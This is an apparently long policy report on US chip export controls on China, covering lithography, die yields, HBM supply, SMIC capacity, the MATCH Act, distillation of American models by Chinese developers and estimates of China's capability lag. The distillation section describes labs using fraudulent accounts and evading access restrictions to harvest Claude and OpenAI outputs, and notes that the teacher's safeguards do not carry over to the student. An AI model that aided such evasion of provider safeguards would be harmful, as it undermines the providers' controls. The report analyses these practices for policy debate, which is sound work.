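where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k is about 0.3 in a good factory. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. The best of them, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35 and gives lines about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and print lines of about 12.

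"7 nanometres" is the trade name of a generation of chips whose finest wires are about 20 nanometres wide. A factory without EUV can still make these chips by splitting one layer's pattern over several exposures. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so more dies fail.

After each exposure, etching machines cut the pattern into the wafer and deposition machines add thin layers of metal or insulator. Inspection tools look for defects, and metrology tools measure the layers. Exposing a layer several times makes more work for all of these machines, so a factory without EUV needs more of them.

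Memory makers build high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking thin memory chips and connecting them with vertical wires through the silicon. A packaging plant then joins the processor dies and the HBM on one base. Factories test the dies before packaging and the complete accelerator after it.

| Stage | Main suppliers outside China | Limits on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US) | Blacklisted companies such as Huawei can't legally buy it |
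| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | No machine has ever reached China |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, with some machines from Nikon (Japan) | Dutch and Japanese licences for the better machines since 2023 |
| Etching, deposition, inspection, metrology | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Some tools barred from all of China, others only from advanced factories |
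| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | US licence since December 2024 |
| Packaging and testing | TSMC for packaging, Advantest (Japan) and Teradyne (US) for testers | Mostly limits on the dies and HBM that go in |

A Chinese company could avoid most of these limits by having TSMC make its chips. In January 2025, BIS closed that route with what CSIS calls the Foundry Rule, which presumes that an advanced chip needs a licence unless an approved company designed it.

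### The case for equipment controls as a hedge

Equipment controls require less guessing about which chip features will matter than limits on finished chips, which BIS has had to rewrite several times. Epoch AI notes that the versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 for reading prompts and writing answers use the same processor die with different memory. If SMIC, which makes Huawei's most advanced chips in China, can't produce enough of those dies, Huawei will have fewer of both versions. Huawei can't avoid that shortage by slowing the chip's links or reducing its arithmetic performance.

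In effect, the controls limit how many square millimetres of advanced silicon China can produce in a year and how much computing each square millimetre can do. These limits would also constrain future chip designs that need advanced silicon.

That condition may not hold. SMIC can already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The hardware analyst Cunningham concludes from Meituan's description of their memory that they were probably Ascend 910Bs, an older Huawei chip, or something similar. Equipment controls can't stop China from developing AI of that kind, though they affect how many chips it has and how much power those chips use. The small models that Ukraine's army uses don't need chips from an advanced factory.

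Officials also have to guess which tools matter. They restricted HBM because today's accelerators depend on it. If designers could get the same bandwidth from ordinary memory, the limits on HBM tools would lose much of their effect, although the limits on processor dies would remain.

### From wafers to accelerators

Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two dies of about 666 square millimetres each, and SMIC cuts them from wafers 300 millimetres across. The number of whole dies on a wafer is roughly

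n ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A),

where d is the wafer's diameter and A the area of a die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, which gives 106. The second subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge, about 26, leaving 80. CSIS uses the same figure.

Many of those 80 don't work. A source told CSIS that about 20 per cent were fully functional, a share called the yield. If defects fall on the wafer at random, the yield is

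Y = e^(−A × D),

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre. A 20 per cent yield on a die of 6.66 square centimetres means a D of about 0.24. Larger dies fail more often because each one offers more area for a defect to land on.

The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them mainly to improve yield, because TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies and the 950 depends much more on SMIC. In this table, the 910C and the 950 have the same defect rate, and 75 per cent of each survive packaging, the share that CSIS's sources gave for the 910C.

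| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die | 666 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 20% | 38% |
| Working dies per wafer | 16 | 54 |
| Accelerators per wafer | 6 | 20 |
| Accelerators a year from 10,000 wafers a month | 720,000 | 2.4 million |

Because the 950 uses smaller dies than the 910C, Huawei can get more than three times as many accelerators from the same wafers. Each 950 has a lower total processing performance, but a wafer of 950s would still provide about twice as much as a wafer of 910Cs. Smaller dies are a sensible response to poor yields, so equipment controls also leave designers some room to adapt.

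The formula probably slightly overestimates the yield of small dies. For a phone processor of about one square centimetre it predicts nearly 80 per cent, while CSIS puts SMIC's yield on Huawei's phone chips at 50 to 70 per cent. But the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on AI chips had reached about 40 per cent, which would raise output to 12 accelerators per wafer for the 910C and 31 for the 950. CSIS's sources disputed the report and still put the yield at 20 per cent. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that work below full performance.

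Each accelerator also needs a set of HBM, so the annual total is

accelerators = s × the smaller of (working dies ÷ 2) and H,

where H is the number of sets of HBM and s is the share of accelerators that survive packaging. Making 2.4 million Ascend 950s would take about 3.3 million sets, because each failed package wastes its memory too. The SemiAnalysis estimate that McGuire cites, of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, implies that Huawei had only about 270,000 to 400,000 sets. With that supply, HBM would limit production, and extra wafers would add nothing until Huawei had roughly ten times as much memory.

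### What Chinese factories can make

Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ by more than a factor of two. CSIS reported about 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month around the end of 2024, and a target of 50,000 by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives what it calls a conservative estimate of 45,000 by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), summarising a February 2026 Nikkei report, puts the current output of all Chinese companies below 20,000, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years.

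The figures may differ partly because some measure capacity and others measure output. But if Nikkei is right about output, SMIC fell far short of its target, and a shortage of tools would be an obvious explanation. None of these figures comes from SMIC.

Huawei doesn't get all of the wafers, because SMIC also uses its advanced lines to make phone processors and chips for other AI chip companies. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* reports that Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025 and planned to make 500,000 in 2026, although about four in five of its dies fail. That yield of about 20% is closer to the one CSIS reported for Huawei than to the Financial Times's figure.

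The US Commerce Department expected all of China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans predicted that Huawei alone would make 300,000 to 400,000. These estimates are poor evidence of what SMIC can make, because many of the chips could contain dies made by TSMC. TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies for companies that secretly bought them for Huawei, according to CSIS, or nearly three million, according to McGuire. Three million dies would be enough for about 1.1 million finished 910Cs at the packaging yield above. McGuire suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of the 910-series chips. The Ascend 950 is a better test of the equipment controls because Huawei can't make it from its old stock of dies.

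SMIC has also improved its process without EUV. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, based on a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, found that the new process is denser than SMIC's 7-nanometre process but still much less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. TSMC has made 5-nanometre chips in volume since 2020. Phone processors are also much smaller than AI dies, so SMIC could make enough chips for phones on the new process long before its yields were good enough for accelerators.

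CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, is the country's main hope for producing HBM. It has plenty of money to expand. Its shares rose nearly 500 per cent on their first day of trading in 2026, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed a $7 billion supply agreement with it. But both reflect demand for CXMT's memory in general, and ordinary memory is much easier to make than HBM. Huawei's output over the next two years may depend more on how fast CXMT learns to stack chips reliably than on anything SMIC does.

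### Stockpiles and borrowed machines

Factories use chipmaking machines for many years, so a ban on new sales does not stop existing production. SMIC had been making 7-nanometre chips since July 2021, more than a year before the first American package of controls. Before the Dutch restrictions began, it had also bought enough immersion machines to make 85,000 advanced wafers a month. CSIS found that the shortage was in American tools for etching, deposition, inspection and metrology.

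SMIC then obtained many of those tools too. Under the American rules, companies could sell some equipment to Chinese factories that made older chips but not to those that made advanced ones. Industry sources told CSIS that two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, bought tools legally after promising to make only older chips and denying any link to Huawei. The two companies didn't have enough customers to use all the tools, so in late 2024 they agreed to sell some. Those tools moved to SMIC's advanced factory in Shanghai, along with equipment from a Huawei factory in Dongguan.

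Huawei also stockpiled at least a year's supply of HBM, mostly from Samsung, while Washington was still preparing its ban. New factories create another gap in the controls. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, a Nikkei Asia article, reports that Dongguan Guangmao, founded in late 2023 with support from Huawei and the city government, wants to make chips more advanced than 10 nanometres. SemiAnalysis notes that export controls don't cover all of Huawei's new factories.

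All this makes equipment controls slow to take effect. In 2022 and 2023 they first set off a rush to buy equipment, and for the next two years Huawei could use stockpiled memory chips and dies made by TSMC. But equipment controls should stay effective longer than limits on finished chips. A smuggler can carry a few hundred accelerators across a border, while an EUV machine fills a large room and needs the manufacturer's engineers to install it. ASML's chief executive has said that without EUV, China will lag 10 to 15 years behind the West.

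### Could China build the machines itself?

ASML argues that a blockade would speed up China's own toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML has an interest in saying so, since it expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue this year, but the argument is reasonable. A Chinese factory has little reason to risk its yields on an untested Chinese machine if it can buy ASML's. If it can't, it may have no choice.

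China is making a large effort to build its own chipmaking equipment. CSIS cites a report that Huawei is spending $1.66 billion on an equipment research centre in Shanghai and has hired veterans of ASML, Applied Materials and other foreign companies. An investor in Shenzhen described a second centre there, where thousands of people work on EUV. JHICC, a former memory maker that the US blacklisted, now lets Chinese toolmakers test their machines on a working production line, giving them practice they used to lack. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70 per cent self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028.

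When Ren said this, CSIS saw no credible way for China to obtain EUV in the near term, though it took China's longer-term effort seriously. Chinese toolmakers are likely to replace foreign etching and deposition machines first, because those markets have several suppliers and the machines are less demanding to build. China's continued purchases from ASML suggest lithography will take much longer.

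### The MATCH Act and the need for allies

A bill that Congress may pass this month tries to close most of these gaps. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in April, would change the rules in four main ways:

- It would ban certain tools from the whole of China, including all immersion DUV machines and the tools that make HBM's vertical wires, with an exception for existing factories that foreign companies own there.
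- It would cut off every factory of SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and two other chipmakers, along with their affiliates. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that lawmakers want to stop these companies from buying tools for older plants and moving them to advanced ones.
- It would also stop Chinese toolmakers from buying components.
- It would restrict servicing, which includes repairs, software updates and advice by telephone.

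The servicing rule could take effect much faster than the other rules, because it affects machines that SMIC already has. Lithography machines need frequent adjustment, and a factory's yield would probably fall if it couldn't get help from the manufacturer. In the example above, a fall in the 910C's yield from 20 to 15 per cent would cut SMIC's output by a quarter with the same number of machines.

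Beyond its fixed list, the bill covers a tool only if China and the other countries it targets can't make enough comparable ones to meet three-quarters of their demand. This test is sensible because a ban on a machine that China can easily replace would hurt only the foreign seller.

Negotiators have already weakened some of the proposed equipment controls. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes an amendment that removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching machines, which cut very deep holes at low temperature. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the latest version would let companies such as ASML service restricted tools in China with American permission. The effect of the servicing restriction would then depend on how many requests officials grant.

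On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). Faisal says this was the last approval the sponsors needed. The act isn't law yet, but it has a good chance because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

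The bill would need the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan. It gives them 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, which American officials can extend once by 90 days. If they refuse, the US would claim authority over their machines because these contain American parts or chips made with American technology. Chinese companies could stockpile machines during those five to eight months, a risk the bill itself mentions. Before the HBM ban, Huawei stored a year's supply of HBM in about five months.

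The Dutch government strongly objects to the US bill. The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions could end ASML's business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Dutch members of parliament then wrote to Congress that the bill risked undermining the advantage it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Washington could probably force ASML to comply for now, because its machines depend on American components. But a toolmaker that expects more such orders has a reason to design those components out, and the US has no replacement for ASML if the alliance breaks down. Digital Today's *US Congress introduces bill to tighten chip tool export controls to China* names only one other foreign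 source of China's immersion machines, Nikon, so the Dutch and Japanese governments could cut off China's foreign supply if they acted together.

### Is Huawei falling behind or close to self-sufficient?

McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, concluded that Huawei can't catch Nvidia. In the study's central case, Huawei makes one million AI chips in 2026, half of them 950s, and two million in 2027. The high case doubles both numbers, but Huawei would still produce no more than about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in any year. In McGuire's account, the equipment controls keep SMIC stuck at 7 nanometres, while TSMC keeps making more and better chips for Nvidia.

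Cunningham, writing in mid-2026, thinks China's AI hardware is approaching practical self-sufficiency, though it needs a lot of chips, power and engineering to get there. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips could meet all the demand from DeepSeek's paying customers and handle much of its later-stage training. Between 50,000 and 100,000 Ascend 950s could support developing a model on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which some Western commentators consider a frontier model, if the chips were available for much of a year.

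These conclusions are compatible. Cunningham's larger project would need only a tenth to a fifth of the 950s in McGuire's central case for 2026. Huawei could fall further behind Nvidia every year and still supply a few Chinese laboratories with enough chips to train strong models, though it would have much more trouble supplying a whole economy.

McGuire's forecast depends mainly on production, and the worked example shows how easily the forecast could be wrong in either direction. If HBM stays as scarce as it was in 2025, Huawei won't reach even the central case. If CXMT solves the memory problem, 10,000 wafers a month could be enough to exceed the central case for 2027, though Nvidia would still be ahead. Cunningham's optimism depends more on whether huge clusters of Huawei chips can run for months without failing, and the evidence for that is thin. LongCat performs below the leading models,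 and DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for the most important training runs.

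## Can a developer train on a rival's outputs instead of buying chips?

A developer that can't get enough chips from Nvidia or Huawei can still collect answers from a model that someone else trained with far more chips. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. American chip controls don't cover those outputs, and in 2026 distillation became almost as big a dispute between Washington and Beijing as the chips themselves.

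### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next and then picking one. Asked for the capital of Australia, the stronger model, or teacher, might give Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 6 per cent and Melbourne 1 per cent. In the original form of distillation, the weaker model, or student, learns to match all these numbers. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, training reduces

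loss = −Σ p(v) × log q(v),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The student learns the right answer and also which wrong answers the teacher considers nearly right.

This form requires the teacher's full list of probabilities. A company has that for its own models, and anyone can get it from an open-weight model. A paid service normally returns only text, or at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. A rival that uses such a service has to fine-tune its model on the text, which means training an existing model a little further on new examples. The loss for each token is then just

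−log q(y),

where y is the token that the teacher wrote. Over many answers, this averages out to the first formula, because the teacher writes "Canberra" about 90 times in 100 and "Sydney" about 6 times. Text therefore teaches the same thing, but the student needs many more examples. Epoch AI thinks "distillation" is the wrong word for this second method, but governments and companies use it for both.

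A rival model's outputs are most useful for training when they include its reasoning steps. The final answer to a mathematics problem is, by itself, little help in training a model to solve the next one. Some American companies hide their models' reasoning partly for this reason, as Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025.

A teacher model can also help with the student's reinforcement learning (RL) by writing new tasks or scoring the student's attempts. This could be valuable to a developer that has run short of problems whose answers a program can check.

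### What passes to the student

DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on outputs from R1. The table gives the percentage scores that Epoch AI lists. Sizes include only the parameters used for each token. MATH is a set of competition problems, mostly easier than AIME's.

| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
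| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

On AIME, the largest student scores about nine-tenths as high as R1, and the smallest little more than a third as high. On GPQA, the smallest student does only slightly better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, since each question has four possible answers.

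The 7-billion-parameter student beats GPT-4o by 46 points on AIME but only about equals it on GPQA. A small model seems to learn a way of working through problems more easily than it learns the knowledge the problems require. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, likewise tend to do worse on tests of factual recall. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundredth of its teacher's size could match its broad range of abilities.

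Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that when a student model learns a teacher model's general reasoning, it also improves in subjects the copied text hardly mentions, including biology and hacking. The paper gives no figures for this, so it is hard to tell how far the improvement spreads. Anthropic also says the teacher's safeguards don't pass to the student.

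### How much compute it saves

Epoch AI compared the distilled Qwen models with ordinary models that reach the same scores. Distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. This large difference suggests that neither test is a good guide to overall ability. Developers may also tune distilled models to well-known tests.

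Broader comparisons show smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests while using a sixth as many training tokens. Other improvements contributed, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six in this case. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. These reductions in tokens and parameters don't convert directly into FLOP savings. In April 2026 Epoch AI concluded, with little confidence, that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

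The copying itself costs very little. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude models. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* gives a price of $25 per million tokens for output from Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, 100 billion tokens cost $2.5 million, less than 2 per cent of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. Fine-tuning a model like DeepSeek's V3 on all of them would take

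6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.2 × 10²² FLOP,

which is under 1 per cent of V3's pretraining, or about nine hours on the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips and therefore strengthens the case for export controls. By this report's arithmetic, collecting the text and fine-tuning on it need few chips, while pretraining the student's base model beforehand and running reinforcement learning afterward need many. Epoch AI cites researcher Nathan Lambert's view that a model usually learns to reason across many kinds of task through its own large-scale trial and error, which copied answers can't fully replace. Anthropic's conclusion is therefore partly right, but because of the chips needed for pretraining and reinforcement learning, which distillation doesn't replace.

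### Borrowing the leader's compute

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, mainly helps followers, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. The leader can distil its own models into cheaper ones, but that doesn't improve its best model. If the leader has ten times the follower's compute and distillation cuts the compute the follower needs to a quarter, the leader's effective advantage falls to 2.5 times. Better algorithms, by contrast, are available to any developer that learns of them, and many help the developer with the most chips at least as much as its rivals.

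A developer that trains on a rival's outputs benefits from the compute the rival used for training. This is consistent with the claim that frontier AI needs a lot of compute, since someone had to train the rival's model, but it weakens the claim that nothing can replace a developer's own chips.

A developer that only trains on a rival's outputs has no obvious way to surpass that rival. It could improve its model further with its own reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI notes that catching up makes it easier to overtake later. But once it catches up, it has to make further progress itself, with fewer chips than its rival.

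Copiers also can't start until a model is released, but they can start soon afterwards. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If an American company used a model internally for six months before selling it, copiers would start six months later. By September 2026, Anthropic had found attempts by seven Chinese laboratories to distil its generally available models, but none to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. Withholding models is probably the surest defence, but the leading developer then loses sales that help pay for its chips.

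### The allegations and the replies

In early 2025, OpenAI was the first to accuse DeepSeek of training on a rival's outputs. Amodei told ChinaTalk at the time that he hadn't looked closely at OpenAI's evidence and couldn't say whether the claim was accurate. A year later, according to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs.

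DeepSeek has said that it trained V3 on naturally occurring web text and did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI. That statement doesn't rule out ChatGPT output that other people posted online, and it doesn't cover R1. R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, was given no worked solutions during reinforcement learning (RL), so copied reasoning can't directly explain its progress at that stage. But copied text in the base model's training data could have made the RL easier.

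In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reported that Anthropic had written to two senators about another campaign, which it linked to Alibaba. Anthropic raised the totals again in a September report.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
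|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |

DeepSeek, the company that American politicians complain about most, accounts for less than 1 per cent of the February total. If its exchanges were about as long as MiniMax's, they contained roughly a billion tokens, about a quarter of the number needed to distil R1.

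Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, request metadata, and the timing of product launches. In some cases it matched the activity to particular researchers or to the public profiles of senior staff, and other companies confirmed part of it. This evidence is fairly specific, but most of it is in records that outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic also favours export controls and competes with the companies it accuses. In September it further accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers, and of keeping Claude's answers for training.

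The US government took up the accusations in April 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described coordinated campaigns to "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models" in a memo quoted by ASIS, an association for security professionals. Two days later, Reuters reported that the State Department had told its embassies to warn other governments. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless".

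In September a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), went further. It names six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to Anthropic's original three, and describes distillation as the "core" of how they develop AI. The agencies infer this from the campaigns' sophistication and their scale, which they put at billions of tokens. The inference is weak, because the number of tokens doesn't show how much the models improved. Billions of tokens is a small fraction of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek's V3 trained on, but a few billion well-chosen tokens can teach a student model a lot.

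Some details in the advisory are also odd. It lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek first released V3 and R1. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, which may explain some entries, but these two came out after the period the advisory gives. For Moonshot, the list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download.

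The best public evidence that distillation is common comes from Chinese researchers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In late 2024, for instance, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked out roughly 5,000 of o1's answers and made 10,750 examples from them, in two languages, to train a Qwen model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training text for smaller Qwen models. These papers don't show that Chinese companies built their flagship models this way.

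Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment.

### The crackdown of autumn 2026

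The security agencies advised American companies to watch for suspicious patterns of use, share what they found with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The altered answers would be less useful as training data, but honest customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers.

Zhou (2026) explained in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic introduced new safeguards in October, including a limit on users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation. The US government had done less, and by mid-October it had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation.

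Safeguards against distillation may already be working. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month but hadn't done so. One person familiar with the matter said better safeguards were part of the reason. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company said GLM-5.4 could match models three to four times as large.

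This is one anonymous account of one late model, and AI companies miss deadlines for many reasons. Still, the person blamed the distillation defences for the existing delay, and the November rule on rented chips only for a possible further delay into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the government and American AI companies as clamping down at the same time, so if Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it will be harder to tell how much each measure contributed.

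### How much of the followers' progress comes from copying?

No good estimate exists of how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor among others, including better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says that the advances of the companies it accused of distillation depend "in significant part" on American models, but does not say how large a part.

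To measure how much a rival's outputs help, a developer would have to train the same base model twice, once with those outputs and once without, and compare the results. A company that denies copying has no reason to publish such a comparison. Amodei suggested a statistical test of whether two models share mannerisms, but that would show only that copying took place, not how much it helped.

Epoch AI guesses that a follower would need three to five times as much compute without distillation. Suppose its effective compute otherwise grows twelvefold a year, with methods improving threefold and physical compute growing fourfold. Losing access to American outputs would then cause a one-time delay of roughly five to eight months. If its compute stopped growing and only its methods improved, the delay would be roughly 12 to 18 months. A crackdown on distillation would therefore hurt Chinese developers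 more if the chip controls were also working.

Even under a complete ban, Chinese developers could train on the outputs of any open-weight model, including those of other Chinese companies, and could use the model's full output probabilities as well as its text. But these models are behind the frontier, and some may have gained part of their ability from the American models that the ban would cover.

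## How have Chinese developers fared under the controls since DeepSeek?

Chinese developers were a few months behind the best American models at the start of 2025 and still were in late 2026, with perhaps an eighth of the compute. Critics of the controls overstate the case when they take this as proof that clever engineering can replace chips, because even a large gap in compute implies a lag of less than a year, and Chinese developers have had more chips than the controls were meant to allow.

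### How far behind are they?

Epoch AI measures the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. It assumes that a model with capability c scores about

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

on a test, where d is the test's difficulty and s describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the marks. Software then finds the values of c, d and s that best fit all the results. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

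Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 every frontier model on this index was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The lag ranged from four months to 14. For 2026, Epoch AI's scores make it possible to follow one Chinese developer, Moonshot, from model to model. The lag in this table is the time since an American model first scored as high. K3's score is a preliminary estimate by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

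| Moonshot model | Released | ECI score | First American model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.6 | o3 (April 2025) | 6.7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5.7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 5.1 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 155.5 (estimate) | GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) or GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

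Moonshot's lag seems to have shrunk from nearly seven months to about five, but the scores are uncertain. K2.6's score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159, which could move its lag by months in either direction. Epoch AI's average lag of four months for open-weight models in 2026 is shorter than almost any figure in the table, presumably because Epoch matches scores differently.

Other estimates are similar. DeepSeek puts the lag at three to six months and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, puts it at eight months, according to Huxiu's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), a Chinese translation of an essay by Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic. In November 2026 the writer Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*.

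How far K3 trails depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. More than half of that index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, which are easy for a developer to practise on. Moonshot published results on 35 tests it chose itself. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12, but the list had no tests of long documents and very little mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

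All these lags measure how long ago the frontier was at the level Chinese developers have now reached. scaling01 also estimated how long Chinese developers would take to reach the frontier of April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. If past trends continued, they would reach it 11 months later, around 7 March 2027. That is about twice the backward-looking lag, because American scores had been rising faster than Chinese ones. The difference in ability can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

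American companies also hold some models back. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, and the wait is more than a year if counted from that date. Chinese companies presumably test their models before release too, but scaling01 thinks American safety testing takes about a month longer.

### How large is the compute gap?

Since 2022 the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China. Azhar and Petrovic, who visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics companies, put the ratio at three to one in 2023 and nearly eight to one at the start of 2026. In April 2026, however, Epoch AI guessed that the overall gap hadn't changed much. If Epoch is right, the steady gap would explain a steady lag without Chinese developers being unusually efficient.

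The differences between companies are at least as large. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba has since invested $7.6 billion between July and September 2026, 60 per cent more than a year earlier.

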